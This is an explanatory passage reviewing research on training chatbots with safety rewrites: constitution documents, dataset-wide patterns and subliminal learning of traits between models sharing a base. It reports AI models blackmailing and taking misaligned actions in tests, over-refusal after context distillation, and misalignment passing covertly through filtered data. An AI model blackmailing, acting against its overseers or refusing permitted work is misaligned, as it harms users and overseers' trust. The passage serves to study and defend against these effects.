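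Rules that the examples never demonstrate are harder to teach. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but not in the assignments. The largest model followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents, while a model with 27 billion parameters improved only from 26% to 37%. If a rule matters, at least some replacement responses should demonstrate it.

It is also unclear how long the effect of documents lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and that models trained on such documents kept their advantage through RL on harmless behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that most of the effect disappeared after a model similar to o4-mini trained on reasoning tasks. Its documents were fictional scenarios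 about AIs in general, not explanations of a policy, and its later training included no safety data, which could explain the weaker result. A developer who uses documents should test the model again after the last stage of training.

### Patterns that show only across a whole dataset

A model can also learn something from a set of replacement responses that nobody would notice in any one of them. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear and wrote examples of it doing so. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

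The team then built a three-step check. A language model reads batches of examples and lists recurring patterns, software merges the lists, and a judge model counts how often each pattern occurs in a larger sample. One common pattern was an opening that validated the user's feelings. After the team removed the examples with that opening and retrained the model, the share of its replies that began this way fell from 26% to 20%. Its tendency to confirm delusions hardly changed, so the safety test alone would not have shown the difference.

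Replacement responses for worried users will often begin with sympathy, as the careful answers to the private-messages request do. A chatbot trained on ten thousand such openings could learn to console someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet. Reviewers who approve responses one at a time won't notice the pattern, but counting how many responses in the set open with sympathy takes a few minutes.

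### Subliminal learning

Some of what a model learns may be impossible to find by reading the data at all. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that one model can pick up another's traits from text that has nothing to do with them. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. The procedure is simple:

1. Give a model a trait, for example with a system prompt that says it loves owls. This is the teacher.
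2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard everything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the lists.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

With GPT-4.1, student models named the teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The same thing happened with computer code instead of numbers.

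Harmful traits spread this way too. The researchers made a teacher misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write reasoning for mathematics problems. They kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. Students trained on these solutions began to give misaligned answers, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Number lists from a misaligned teacher had a similar effect, even when the lists contained no numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

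### Why the two models need a common origin

The effect appeared reliably only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting point.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this, and a simplified version is short. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and that learning to love owls has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. For a given input, let *J* be the matrix that shows how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about *Jd*. The student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.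 With learning rate η, that step changes its weights by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

*d* · (η*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = η‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

A squared length is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Unless *Jd* is zero, it moves at least slightly towards everything the teacher learned, including the owls. With different starting weights, the student would have a different *J*, and the overlap could be positive or negative. But the theorem gives only the direction of one small step. A real student takes many steps on sampled text, and we can't tell from the theorem how much of the trait it will pick up.

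### Could the filter have missed something?

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filtering left meaningful references to the traits in the data, which would be a simpler explanation. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Alex Cloud replies that even the model that generated the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones are associated with a trait. The researchers also read many examples themselves and tried language models as detectors, without success.

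A later reproduction supports Cloud. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate lists by a panda-loving teacher from ordinary lists. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A better classifier might still find a pattern. Students from other base models learned almost nothing, which is a stronger argument against Hickok's explanation, because an ordinary hint about owls should work on any capable model.

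The size of the effect varies widely. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a student of an ordinary teacher. For some animals, the student named the teacher's favourite less often than before. Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

The effect also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt. These results make hidden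 traits look less threatening for a developer who retrains a whole model. They don't settle the matter, because the strongest effects came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not publish.

### What this could mean for safety rewrites

None of these experiments used replacement responses, so applying the owl results to safety is an inference. The closest evidence comes from *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), in which a teacher model paraphrased ordinary text without changing its meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal by up to 19 percentage points, in some cases even when the text expressed dislike of that animal. Revising an unsafe answer is similar, but it also changes the content.

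Self-revision meets the condition of a shared base model, because the model that rewrites the answers is usually the one trained on them or a close relative. Context distillation is even more like the owl experiment, but uses a safety prompt instead of the owl prompt. If the safety prompt makes the teacher generally suspicious of users, some of that suspicion might reach the student through answers that look helpful. This could contribute to over-refusal after context distillation, but Meta's visibly overcautious answers already explain much of it for Llama 2.

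There is also evidence that a writer model's faults need not carry over. Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the difficult-advice responses, took misaligned actions in 22% of the tests, while the copy trained on those responses did so in about 1%. The visible content evidently outweighed any hidden signal about blackmail. But the tests covered only a few kinds of behaviour, and the copy could have picked up other traits they didn't measure.

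A model from another family, or a person who actually writes without a model's help, should avoid most of this risk. But if the chatbot then restated their responses in its own words, the training text would again come from a model with the same base as the one being trained.

A developer can check for hidden traits by training two copies of the chatbot, one on the chatbot's own rewrites of flagged turns and the other on an unrelated model's rewrites of the same turns. The developer would then ask both copies questions unrelated to the flagged turns, with and without the system prompt used in training. This is worth trying because, in Google DeepMind's earlier result, Gemini's odd traits disappeared when some of the training answers came from other models.
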